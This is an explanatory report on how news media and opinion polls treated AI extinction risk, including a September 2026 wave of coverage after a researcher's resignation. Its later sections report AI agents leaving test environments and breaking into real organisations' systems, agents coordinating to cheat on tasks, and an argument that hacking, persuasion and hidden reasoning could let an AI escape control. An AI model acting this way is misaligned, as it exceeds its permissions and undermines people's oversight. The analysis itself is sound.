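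Allaham and colleagues compared left-wing and right-wing outlets only in the United States, the country whose media they knew best. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1 percent of articles in right-wing outlets and 24.9 percent in left-wing ones, but the two groups often covered different things. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had shown America's founding fathers as people of color. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color, and about a woman who was wrongfully arrested while eight months pregnant after a facial recognition tool flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

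The safety domain showed a similar split. Left-wing outlets tended to describe technical weaknesses, such as crude safeguards that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets focused on AI that might "annihilate humankind" or escape human control. The researchers give examples of this split but no separate count. Right-wing outlets also supplied only about 6 percent of the American articles, and most of these came from five partisan websites, including Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. The difference is in the same direction as in the 27-country study, but it is weak evidence about large conservative newspapers.

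### Three elite newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. The paper appeared in January 2026, but all the articles in it predate ChatGPT. The researchers selected 208 articles that a newspaper database listed under AI and that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. Nearly half were from the Journal. Three graduate students coded the articles for 40 variables, including the costs and benefits mentioned, the people quoted, and whether the main focus was the past, the present or the future.

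Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present. Only five focused on the future, and four of those stressed benefits. The most common complaint, made in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. A quarter discussed bias and inequality, and a fifth discussed surveillance or privacy. Only a few mentioned a threat to human existence. The journalists rarely used the word "superintelligence", and usually did so to criticize unrealistic visions. Vicsek and colleagues quote one exception, a June 2022 Washington Post opinion piece whose writer worried that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

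The students also found "unforeseen risk or run-away train" in 9 percent of articles. This category is the study's closest measure of loss of control, but it also covers any unexpected consequence, so the 9 percent can't be compared directly with the 7 percent from 27 countries.

The AI scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 wanted more stories about ordinary AI and fewer about superintelligence. A year later, these three newspapers wrote mostly about ordinary AI, but they didn't necessarily pay enough attention to present harms. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses.

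In 52 articles, the only people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and 71 percent of those articles stressed its benefits. Among articles that quoted no such people, 12 percent did. Activists appeared in only eight articles. Company publicity was therefore a better explanation than stories about extinction for any neglect of AI's present harms in these newspapers in 2022.

These results cover three newspapers in one rather quiet year. The newspapers' AI coverage had peaked in 2019 and then declined, before rising sharply in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues think coverage after ChatGPT seems to have amplified predictions of catastrophe, though they didn't measure this.

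### More warnings after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) uses a much larger sample of 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, with ChatGPT's release in the middle.

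The researchers looked for semantic frames, which are much smaller than Entman's frames. A semantic frame is a typical situation that a word brings to mind, with roles for the people and things involved. For example, the word "warning" brings to mind a speaker and a topic. In a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images, the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic. Software labelled these frames in all 49,120 sentences that explicitly mentioned AI.

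Warnings rose from about 8 in every 10,000 labels before ChatGPT's release to 23 afterwards. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. These frames also include theft, weapons and arrests, and in some of the sentences AI was protecting people from the danger, so two annotators read 400 of the sentences, half from before the release and half from after it. The first annotator judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the second judged that it was in 31 and 67.5 percent.

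Part of this increase came from specific present harms, especially fraud and abuse. The other main cause was unexplained mentions of "AI risks" or "AI dangers". The share of sentences about such broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to 28 percent according to one annotator and 30.5 percent according to the other. A reader could take "the risks of AI" to mean extinction, biased hiring or cheating in exams. A researcher who counts these phrases as doom coverage will therefore find much more of it than one who counts only explicit mentions of extinction.

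References to artificial general intelligence appeared in about 1.9 percent of articles about AI both before and after the release, which surprised Ryazanov and colleagues. But the number of articles with such references rose from 15 to 100, because the sites were publishing over six times as many articles about AI. People who just read the news would therefore have come across the idea far more often, and might reasonably have felt that it was suddenly everywhere.

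The 1.9 percent isn't a count of extinction stories, because a journalist can write about AI killing everyone without mentioning general intelligence. The sample also includes the *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter of March 2023 but ends one day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, so it misses nearly all the coverage that followed.

Some of the rise in warnings may also reflect a change in which outlets were covering AI. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the sample come from the first six months, and the five Indian sites had published very little about AI before ChatGPT. If these outlets published warnings more often than sites that had covered AI for longer, warnings would become more common in the sample even if no outlet changed its tone.

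Ryazanov and colleagues also describe a study by Roe and Perkins (2023), who read 671 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in the British media from January to May 2023. Vicsek and colleagues count it among the studies suggesting that the media emphasised risks more after ChatGPT's release than before. Roe and Perkins found no strong political polarisation, which differs from what Allaham and colleagues later found in the United States.

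### Counts from the 2010s

Worry about a machine takeover was a small part of the news before ChatGPT too. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) coded 399 articles published in five newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. Business was the most common main subject. "Threats" were the main subject of 34 articles, about 9 percent. A benefit of AI was mentioned in 52.9 percent of the articles and a risk in 47.6 percent.

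The coders also rated how specific each discussion was. Journalists were fairly concrete about job losses, privacy and misuse, but vague about threats to human existence and runaway machines. Vague warnings therefore predate ChatGPT, though they became more common after it.

The smallest figure is 0.2 percent of AI articles in 2020, from a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021). *Contending Frames* searched 125,567 American articles that mentioned AI, from 2012 to 2020, for phrases typical of four themes. The 0.2 percent is for "Killer Robots", a theme mainly about autonomous weapons, though its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". Its share peaked in 2015, when campaigners for a ban on such weapons were especially active. The theme of AI as a race or contest accounted for 1.3 percent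 of AI articles in 2020.

More than 95 percent of the articles matched none of the four themes, partly because the collection contained a lot of routine financial news and press releases. The computer search also looked only for fixed phrases, so it would have missed an article that said "AI could kill us all" unless it also contained one of the listed terms. The 0.2 percent figure is therefore better evidence of a decline since 2015 than of how rare the subject was.

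Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed this older research and noted that most studies found a positive tone overall, which became slightly more negative over time. None of the studies gives much support to the belief that the press has always treated AI as a monster.

### Why the figures differ

The researchers measured different things, so their results, which range from 0.2 to about 9 percent, don't necessarily conflict. The 0.2 percent is for a list of phrases, the 1.9 percent for a technical term, the 7.2 percent for a category that a language model applied, and the two figures of about 9 percent for categories that students applied to elite newspapers.

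The search terms also affect extinction's measured share of coverage, because they determine which articles count toward the total. Allaham and colleagues searched for "virtual reality", "facial recognition" and "autonomous vehicles" as well as AI itself. Articles on those subjects seldom discuss extinction, so including them lowers its share. They also took some terms from reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI has failed or caused harm. This probably brought in a few more stories about actual damage than a search for "AI" alone.

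Counting only headlines could make the share of coverage about extinction look too high or too low. Articles about the containment theorem were often more cautious than their headlines, so a study of headlines would have made the coverage look more certain than it was. A headline count also misses articles that mention existential risk only in the text, as many of the 196 British articles that Horváthová collected did. Allaham and colleagues would count an article with one sentence about extinction the same as an article entirely about it.

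Paywalls are harder to correct for. Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites from the start, including The New York Times and The Washington Post. Those are two of the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, so the two samples have almost nothing in common. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they wanted, although these included several hundred from each of those two newspapers. If free websites depend more on alarming stories to attract readers, samples like these exaggerate the press's overall attention to extinction. Nobody knows whether they do, because the researchers couldn't read the missing articles. Allaham and colleagues also covered only articles in English, and none from Latin America.

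Extinction can also make up a small share of articles but get a large share of attention. Suppose a newspaper publishes 600 articles about AI in a year, and 30 of them, or 5 percent, are about extinction. Of the 36 AI stories that reach the front page that year, 12 are about extinction. A researcher who counts every article will report 5 percent, while a commuter who glances at the front page every morning will see extinction in a third of the AI stories. Both are right, and their figures differ because the editor put 40 percent of the extinction stories on the front page but only about 4 percent of the others.

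These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be more or less dramatic. The percentages above don't account for where an article appeared or how many people read it, so they are good evidence of what journalists write but much weaker evidence of what readers see.

The counts are also out of date. The most recent articles in any of them are from October 2024, almost a year before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and almost two years before the wave of extinction coverage in September 2026. AI systems have become far more capable since the counts ended, and more prominent people have warned about them. The counts therefore can't show whether people who now complain that the news is full of extinction are wrong.

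## The wave of extinction coverage in September 2026

A researcher resigned on a Tuesday in September 2026, and by the following Monday two American television networks were opening their evening news with his warning of extinction and the president was calling it a hoax. The original warnings were a few short posts on social media, so anyone can compare them with the news coverage.

### A resignation and a reply

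On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post that the headlines drew on, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private.

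His reasons concerned where the technology was going. He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" to emerge and acquire "real power and resources", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an early version of the Associated Press story. The next evening he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that today's models scared him less than the idea of AI that could "make itself more intelligent", a process I. J. Good described in 1965.

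The blogger paddo (2026) quotes more of the thread in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed "no one else will act responsibly", and so felt they had to get there first. He objected to a private company launching the final stage from its "Slack", the chat program its staff use. He thought a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon named two participants in the AI race and explained why they continued, whereas many articles describe a race that nobody seems to have chosen.

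Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied 83 minutes later. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to".

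Other researchers followed, and Zeteo collected their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that nobody yet had a viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that Turner's job had been to prevent this. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, answered the suspicion that such warnings were marketing by offering to give up all his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival.

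Similar warnings had attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Coxon's first post passed 100 million within days and had 169 million by 13 September. To explain the wider reach, Lichtenberg points to Hubinger's support and the quick response from both American parties. paddo also thinks the replies made the difference. Zeteo's view counts from 10 September fit this explanation, since Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and the post he was answering had 24.1 million.

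Another possible reason is that AI agents had broken into real companies' computers that summer, which made the warning easier to believe. The publicity was also well prepared. According to sceptics cited by paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movements from which much AI safety research grew, saw "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation, and gave this as the reason the subject went mainstream (Torres, 2026, in *AI Safety, Explained*). But paddo considered it an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. Planning could explain why so many people saw the warning, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true. All these causes were present in the same week, so this case alone can't show how much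 each contributed.

### From the wire service to the president

The Associated Press supplies stories to thousands of outlets, so its choices matter more than most. Its version of 9 September quoted only Coxon and a line from Anthropic about putting safety before speed. By the next morning, *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) also included Senator Bernie Sanders, who promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, who wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. It also added a sentence about unnamed skeptics, who saw such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. The column *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) made the same criticism in October.

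No independent researcher assessed Coxon's claim in either version. Readers learned that he expected machines to become superhuman hackers, but not why such a machine would turn against people. An argument such as the paperclip maximiser, or Hubinger's remark that nobody had a plan for alignment, would have given them something to judge. Instead, they could only decide whether to trust Coxon, as with the machine-learning researchers in the surveys.

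Neither version mentioned deepfakes, biased decisions or lost jobs. Those subjects came up in the replies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that AI was already causing harm and that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. The same division appeared in 2023, when Stephen Marche's Guardian article presented extinction as the rival camp's concern. People who read only the news story would have missed the present harms, which appeared in rebuttals that treated extinction mainly as a mistake.

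Marcus also criticised people who were spreading falsehoods about Coxon, and he valued the thread for revealing what staff at the two companies were thinking. He wrote that some of what Coxon said was true and some was speculative, and that the media too rarely distinguished between the two. Coxon had heard colleagues say they were frightened, so he could testify to their fear. He had no such authority on whether the fear was justified, which was a matter of forecasting. The sentence about people who "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone contains both claims, and a hurried reader could easily take evidence of the fear as evidence that it is justified.

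Politicians and executives kept the story in the news. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. At the weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the development of AI. In it he also warned, Franzen reports, that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They differed over the remedy, because Amodei had ruled out a halt to training in his essay.

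The next morning, NBC's *Today* opened with the words "Doomsday warning!" Savannah Guthrie, the presenter, told viewers that the country's leading AI developers wanted a slowdown and believed "humanity itself is at risk". The same day, Garfinkle (2026) argued in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the message was old and that people were now scared enough to believe it.

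President Donald Trump responded that afternoon on his network, Truth Social. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote, as quoted in an AFP report published by RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He called it a hoax that AI would take over and destroy the world, and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He compared these fears to warnings about climate change. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reported three posts in quick succession. Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026).

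Hubinger's post did not mention robots, although Coxon had asked television viewers to imagine "a million drones" activating around the world. Trump's marching robots were closer to *The Terminator* than to anything Hubinger feared, and they were easier to laugh at. For journalists, Trump's posts turned a dispute about evidence into a clash of personalities. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president had recast the debate in "starkly personal terms". David Muir opened ABC's evening news with Trump rejecting the warnings "even as three of the top AI rivals" agreed that it was time to slow down. Viewers learned from this opening who disagreed with whom, but not what Trump or the rivals knew about AI.

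### What changed in the retelling

Chen (2026), an article on a small site, merged the two warnings in its headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. Hubinger gave the 10 percent figure, for the ten years to September 2036. "By 2030" came from Coxon's phrase "end of the decade", but he gave no probability. The article's text attributes both statements correctly, so the mistake is only in the headline and the summary that search engines display.

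If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about a 4.4 percent chance by the end of 2030. The headline more than doubles that figure. Hubinger didn't say how he thought the risk was spread over the decade, and his 10 percent was a minimum, so this only illustrates the size of the error. Someone could also agree with Marcus' headline that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 and still accept Hubinger's estimate for 2036.

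Larger outlets mostly got the figure right. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the ten-year period and correctly attributed the figure to an Anthropic safety researcher. Lichtenberg in Fortune and Franzen in VentureBeat also included the ten-year period. paddo quoted Hubinger correctly, but the blog's summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", the same mistake Chen made.

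ABC kept the ten-year timeframe but misattributed the estimate. Muir credited the "greater than 10% chance" to "a former AI researcher", which viewers would have taken to mean Coxon. This made it sound like the view of someone who had quit, when it came from the person in charge of the problem at Anthropic. *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (Fox News, 2026), the source of the quotation, dates the broadcast to 15 September. It probably aired on the 14th, because a NewsBusters writer was already discussing Muir's introduction at 1:11 a.m. on the 15th.

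The coverage also dropped Hubinger's hedges about Anthropic's plans. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted his statement in full but then paraphrased it as meaning that Anthropic had no plan and was "not on a path to finding one". Hubinger's phrase, "not clearly on track", had left open the possibility that the company was on track. Chen put "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" in quotation marks, though Hubinger had written that there was not yet such a plan.

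News outlets and commentators described Coxon's experience differently. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story referred to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", which implied that he had spent all three years at Anthropic. According to Marcus, Coxon worked for about three years in all, mostly at OpenAI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer left out the earlier experience that made Coxon worth listening to when he said he was surprised that Coxon could be so sure after "six weeks on the job" (post reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Osterhout, 2026).

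Some changes made the story less frightening. The Associated Press softened "kill us all" to "threaten human life", while Zeteo ran a headline about nine experts warning that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon". One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he didn't know what his probabilities were on "literal extinction", though he found the pace terrifying. But Zeteo challenged its experts more than the Associated Press had, asking why they had kept quiet for so long and whether they would really give up their shares.

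Some critics complained that the warning lacked a remedy. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) objected that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" Coxon's thread did suggest a temporary ban, but that is up to governments, and viewers who had just heard that everyone might die would still not have known what to do themselves.

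### Who counted the broadcasts

The people who monitored the television coverage most closely had a political interest in it. NewsBusters belongs to the Media Research Center, an American conservative group whose stated mission is to "document and combat the falsehoods and censorship of the news media". NewsBusters was also one of the five partisan sites that supplied most of the right-wing American articles in Allaham and colleagues' six-country study. Fox News competes with ABC, NBC and CBS for viewers, and its columnists often accuse those networks of bias.

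Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, called AI the "consensus top story" of the three evening newscasts on 14 September. That claim covers only one evening, but it is easy to check against recordings. Bonilla also thought that ABC and NBC were echoing "hysterical fears" and that CBS let viewers decide for themselves. This is an opinion, and Bonilla tied it to a theory that the media were campaigning for regulation that would benefit the large AI companies.

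The evidence in the two Fox News columns consists of quotations, such as Guthrie's "Doomsday warning!" and Coxon's remark on MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. These prove that presenters and guests used alarming language, but not how often, because a columnist who wants to demonstrate panic has no reason to quote the calm segments. Measuring the frequency would require a content analysis of every AI story on the three networks that month, counting how many mentioned extinction, present harms or both.

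Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) makes a more careful claim than its headline. The columnist described a "tidal wave" of coverage and complained that its "sheer volume" had created a sense of crisis, but didn't accuse most of the media of joining the doomsayers. This is a claim about agenda-setting, not framing, since even balanced reports could make the question seem urgent if there were enough of them. Polls taken that month give some idea of whether people became more afraid, which the broadcasts themselves can't show.

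Critics with less of a stake also found fault with the coverage. *On the Media*, a public radio programme about journalism, devoted its episode of 19 September to what it called a "feverish debate", under the title *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (WNYC Studios). Three days later an Irish Times media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), complained that the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". The Fox News columnist had said something similar, that journalists had little idea how serious the threat was and could hardly be expected to know when the experts disagreed. CBS at least put the question to some experts later in the month, in CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*

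The coverage in September 2026 drew attention because it was exceptional, so it is a poor guide to how much of the year's AI coverage concerned extinction. It is good evidence of how a particular claim spread from a social media post to a newscast, and of the errors introduced along the way. It cannot show that coverage of Coxon displaced stories about fraud or biased software, since that would require knowing what editors would have run if he had kept his job.

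### Break-ins that had already happened

The 2023 statement on extinction warned of something that had not yet happened, but in 2026 reporters could point to recent events. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that their models had, in the Associated Press's summary, "broken out" of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

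Coverage of the extinction warnings used these incidents as evidence. The Associated Press mentioned them in the third paragraph of its report on Coxon. On *Today*, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic said that people should be "extremely worried" and described how AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Guthrie then raised the possibility of "apocalyptic outcomes". Coxon told Fox News that he saw very intelligent systems and "hard proof that we don't know how to control them".

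The incidents fall on both sides of the usual division between present harms and existential risk. They were present harms because organisations had intruders in their systems. They were also cases of AI acting outside its developers' control, which people who call existential risk speculative usually place in the future. Allaham and colleagues counted loss of control as a type of existential risk, so under their rules a sober report on the Hugging Face attack might count as existential coverage even if it never mentioned extinction. Anyone who repeats their study on articles from late 2026 will have to decide how to classify such reports, and the decision could change the result substantially.

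The incidents support one step of the argument that AI could cause extinction. They show that agents can do serious things their developers never wanted, which weakens the objection that loss of control happens only in films. But they aren't evidence that a more capable system would want to kill people or could prevent anyone from stopping it, and the companies were still able to pause their tests. Getting from a break-in to extinction also requires assuming that AI will become much more capable and that methods of control won't keep up. Hubinger and Coxon believe this may well happen, but Guthrie's viewers needed to hear it as a separate claim.

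The phrase "broken out" also obscures a difference between the two companies' incidents. According to Chen, whose article was more exact on this point than the Associated Press, someone had misconfigured a test environment and accidentally given Anthropic's Claude internet access. Claude then got into the systems of three organisations, but Anthropic said that it had not deliberately escaped. OpenAI's model had broken out by itself. We can learn more about the AI from that escape than from an incident that began with a human mistake, though both models went where they had no permission to go.

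People who already expected extinction described the summer in much stronger terms. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post published on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) wrote of AI "civilizations" that formed inside OpenAI, and of swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and investigated their own mortality. (So8res is the username of Nate Soares, the book's co-author.) They also said the events turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. If so, early news reports that relied on those announcements understated what had happened. But "civilizations" suggests much more than unauthorised access does, and the writers had a book to promote and a cause to advance.

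### Even odds in TIME

On 3 October, TIME published the bleakest of the insiders' warnings, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He thought the recent warnings understated the danger and that what people did over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome.

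Irving gave TIME's readers more of an argument than most of September's news did, and they could dispute any of its steps. He argued that four skills would be enough for an AI to kill everyone: hacking, so that it could move between computer systems; persuading people to act for it; hiding its thoughts from them; and planning and coordinating with other agents. He also argued that these are close to the skills companies deliberately train for, and that the most capable recent models increasingly conceal their thoughts.

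News coverage mostly repeated the percentage, which Irving had warned against taking literally. He wrote that he was "not claiming precision" and that the figure reflected how many basic questions about AI remained open. He expected them to stay open until it was too late to change course. People might well answer "about 50 percent" to any question they can't settle, so readers learn at least as much from the number about Irving's uncertainty as about AI. His case for pausing development now doesn't depend on the exact figure, because most people would consider a 10 percent chance of everyone dying reason enough to pause.

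An hour after the essay appeared, the news site Newsroom America summarised it under the headline *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026). The summary kept the caveat about precision but began "TIME is reporting", although TIME had published the essay as opinion. By then, someone who had followed the story since Coxon's resignation would have heard personal estimates of 10 percent from Hinton, more than 10 percent from Hubinger and 50 percent from Irving. Only Hubinger's came with a ten-year limit. The estimates came from three different people, so they did not show that the danger had grown fivefold in a month, as a reader might have concluded.

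## What opinion polls show about public fear of AI

In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent "very" concerned and 35 percent "somewhat". Another 25 percent had little or no concern. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Both results appear in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

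Quinnipiac's question separated harms by who causes them, not by when they happen or how bad they are. The 52 percent who chose humans using AI to harm humanity therefore didn't necessarily put present harms ahead of extinction, since that answer also covers a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen.

### The other September polls

All of these polls came after Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. The pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with 17 percent calling the risk almost certain, 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

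CNN's pollster, SSRS, interviewed 1,206 adults on 16 and 17 September. Kim's *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reported that 88 percent were concerned that AI might one day surpass human intelligence and 12 percent were excited about it. A day later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

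The AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, asked about the speed of AI development rather than its danger. Of the 2,140 adults it interviewed from 24 to 28 September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 8 percent too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with little difference between the parties.

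Public First gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points and AP-NORC one of 2.9, although AP-NORC interviewed slightly more people. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is 0.98 divided by the square root of *n*, which is 2.2 points for 2,064 people. Real samples are less precise because pollsters have to give some answers extra weight to match the population on traits such as age and education. Some pollsters include this loss of precision in the margin and others don't, so a smaller margin doesn't always mean a better poll. The margin also excludes the effect of question wording, which can matter much more.

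### From 73 percent to 16

Depending on the question, the share of Americans who seem to fear that AI will end humanity is anywhere from about three quarters to about one in six:

| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
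| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |

People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as nervous flyers are about plane crashes. Quinnipiac also asked about what AI "could potentially" do, so the 73 percent could include people who put the chance at one in a thousand.

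Politico asked about the size of the risk, but "moderate" has no fixed meaning. One person might rate a 5 percent chance of everyone dying as small because it is unlikely, while another might rate it as significant because everyone would die. "Almost certain" is also unclear, since it could mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or only that it almost certainly could.

Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53 percent of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 63 percent thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI, and 60 percent thought it likely that AI would help solve problems like cancer and climate change. Since 53 and 60 add up to 113, at least 13 percent must have thought both destruction and help with such problems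 likely. Those beliefs are compatible, because AI could help solve the problems before destroying humanity, but some people may call most dramatic statements about AI "somewhat likely".

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, about half the share in the other poll, which used the phrase "destroy humanity". "Go extinct" is narrower, since some people might take "destroy humanity" to mean the ruin of civilisation or of human relationships. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because the other poll covered all adults rather than just voters.

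The lowest figure comes from an August 2025 YouGov poll that asked 1,128 people to pick from a list up to three things that were "the most likely to cause human extinction." YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change, 26 percent a pandemic, 22 percent an asteroid, and 16 percent robots or AI. Two months later, YouGov found that 53 percent expected AI to destroy humanity. More than a third of the country is very unlikely to have changed its mind in between. Someone could think AI likely to destroy humanity and still consider three other things likelier, and the list reminded people of those other things.

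The limit of three choices also affects comparisons between parties. Only 12 percent of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18 percent of Republicans, but 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. In Politico's poll, which didn't make people choose among dangers, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's.

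The figure is also lower when the question doesn't mention AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. YouGov also asked about concern that the technology *will* do so, while Quinnipiac asked only about concern that AI *could* threaten survival.

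Organisations that campaign on AI sometimes put part of their argument into their poll questions. In September 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress had pollsters ask 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, with examples including nuclear weapons and blackmail. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) records 63 percent answering yes, 17 percent no and 20 percent unsure. A "yes" required only that some dangerous use be possible, so the "no" answers are hard to defend. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition under which most products would be rated badly.

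Politico's question on destruction, YouGov's on losing control and Demand Progress's on dangerous uses all happened to produce a result of 63 percent. A campaigner could cite them together and claim that polls keep finding the same thing, although the questions have little in common except AI.

### Stop, slow down or carry on

Two polls taken within days of each other seem to have conflicting results on what Americans want done about AI. In Politico's poll, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because of the benefits. CBS News then reported in the headline on its own poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development "but not stop it".

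Quinnipiac's and Politico's results may differ because the polls offered different options. Quinnipiac gave people four choices for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Politico offered only a pause or carrying on. Someone who wants companies to spend an extra year testing each model would probably choose the pause in Politico's poll and "slow down" in Quinnipiac's, and so would count as a supporter of a halt in the first and an opponent in the second.

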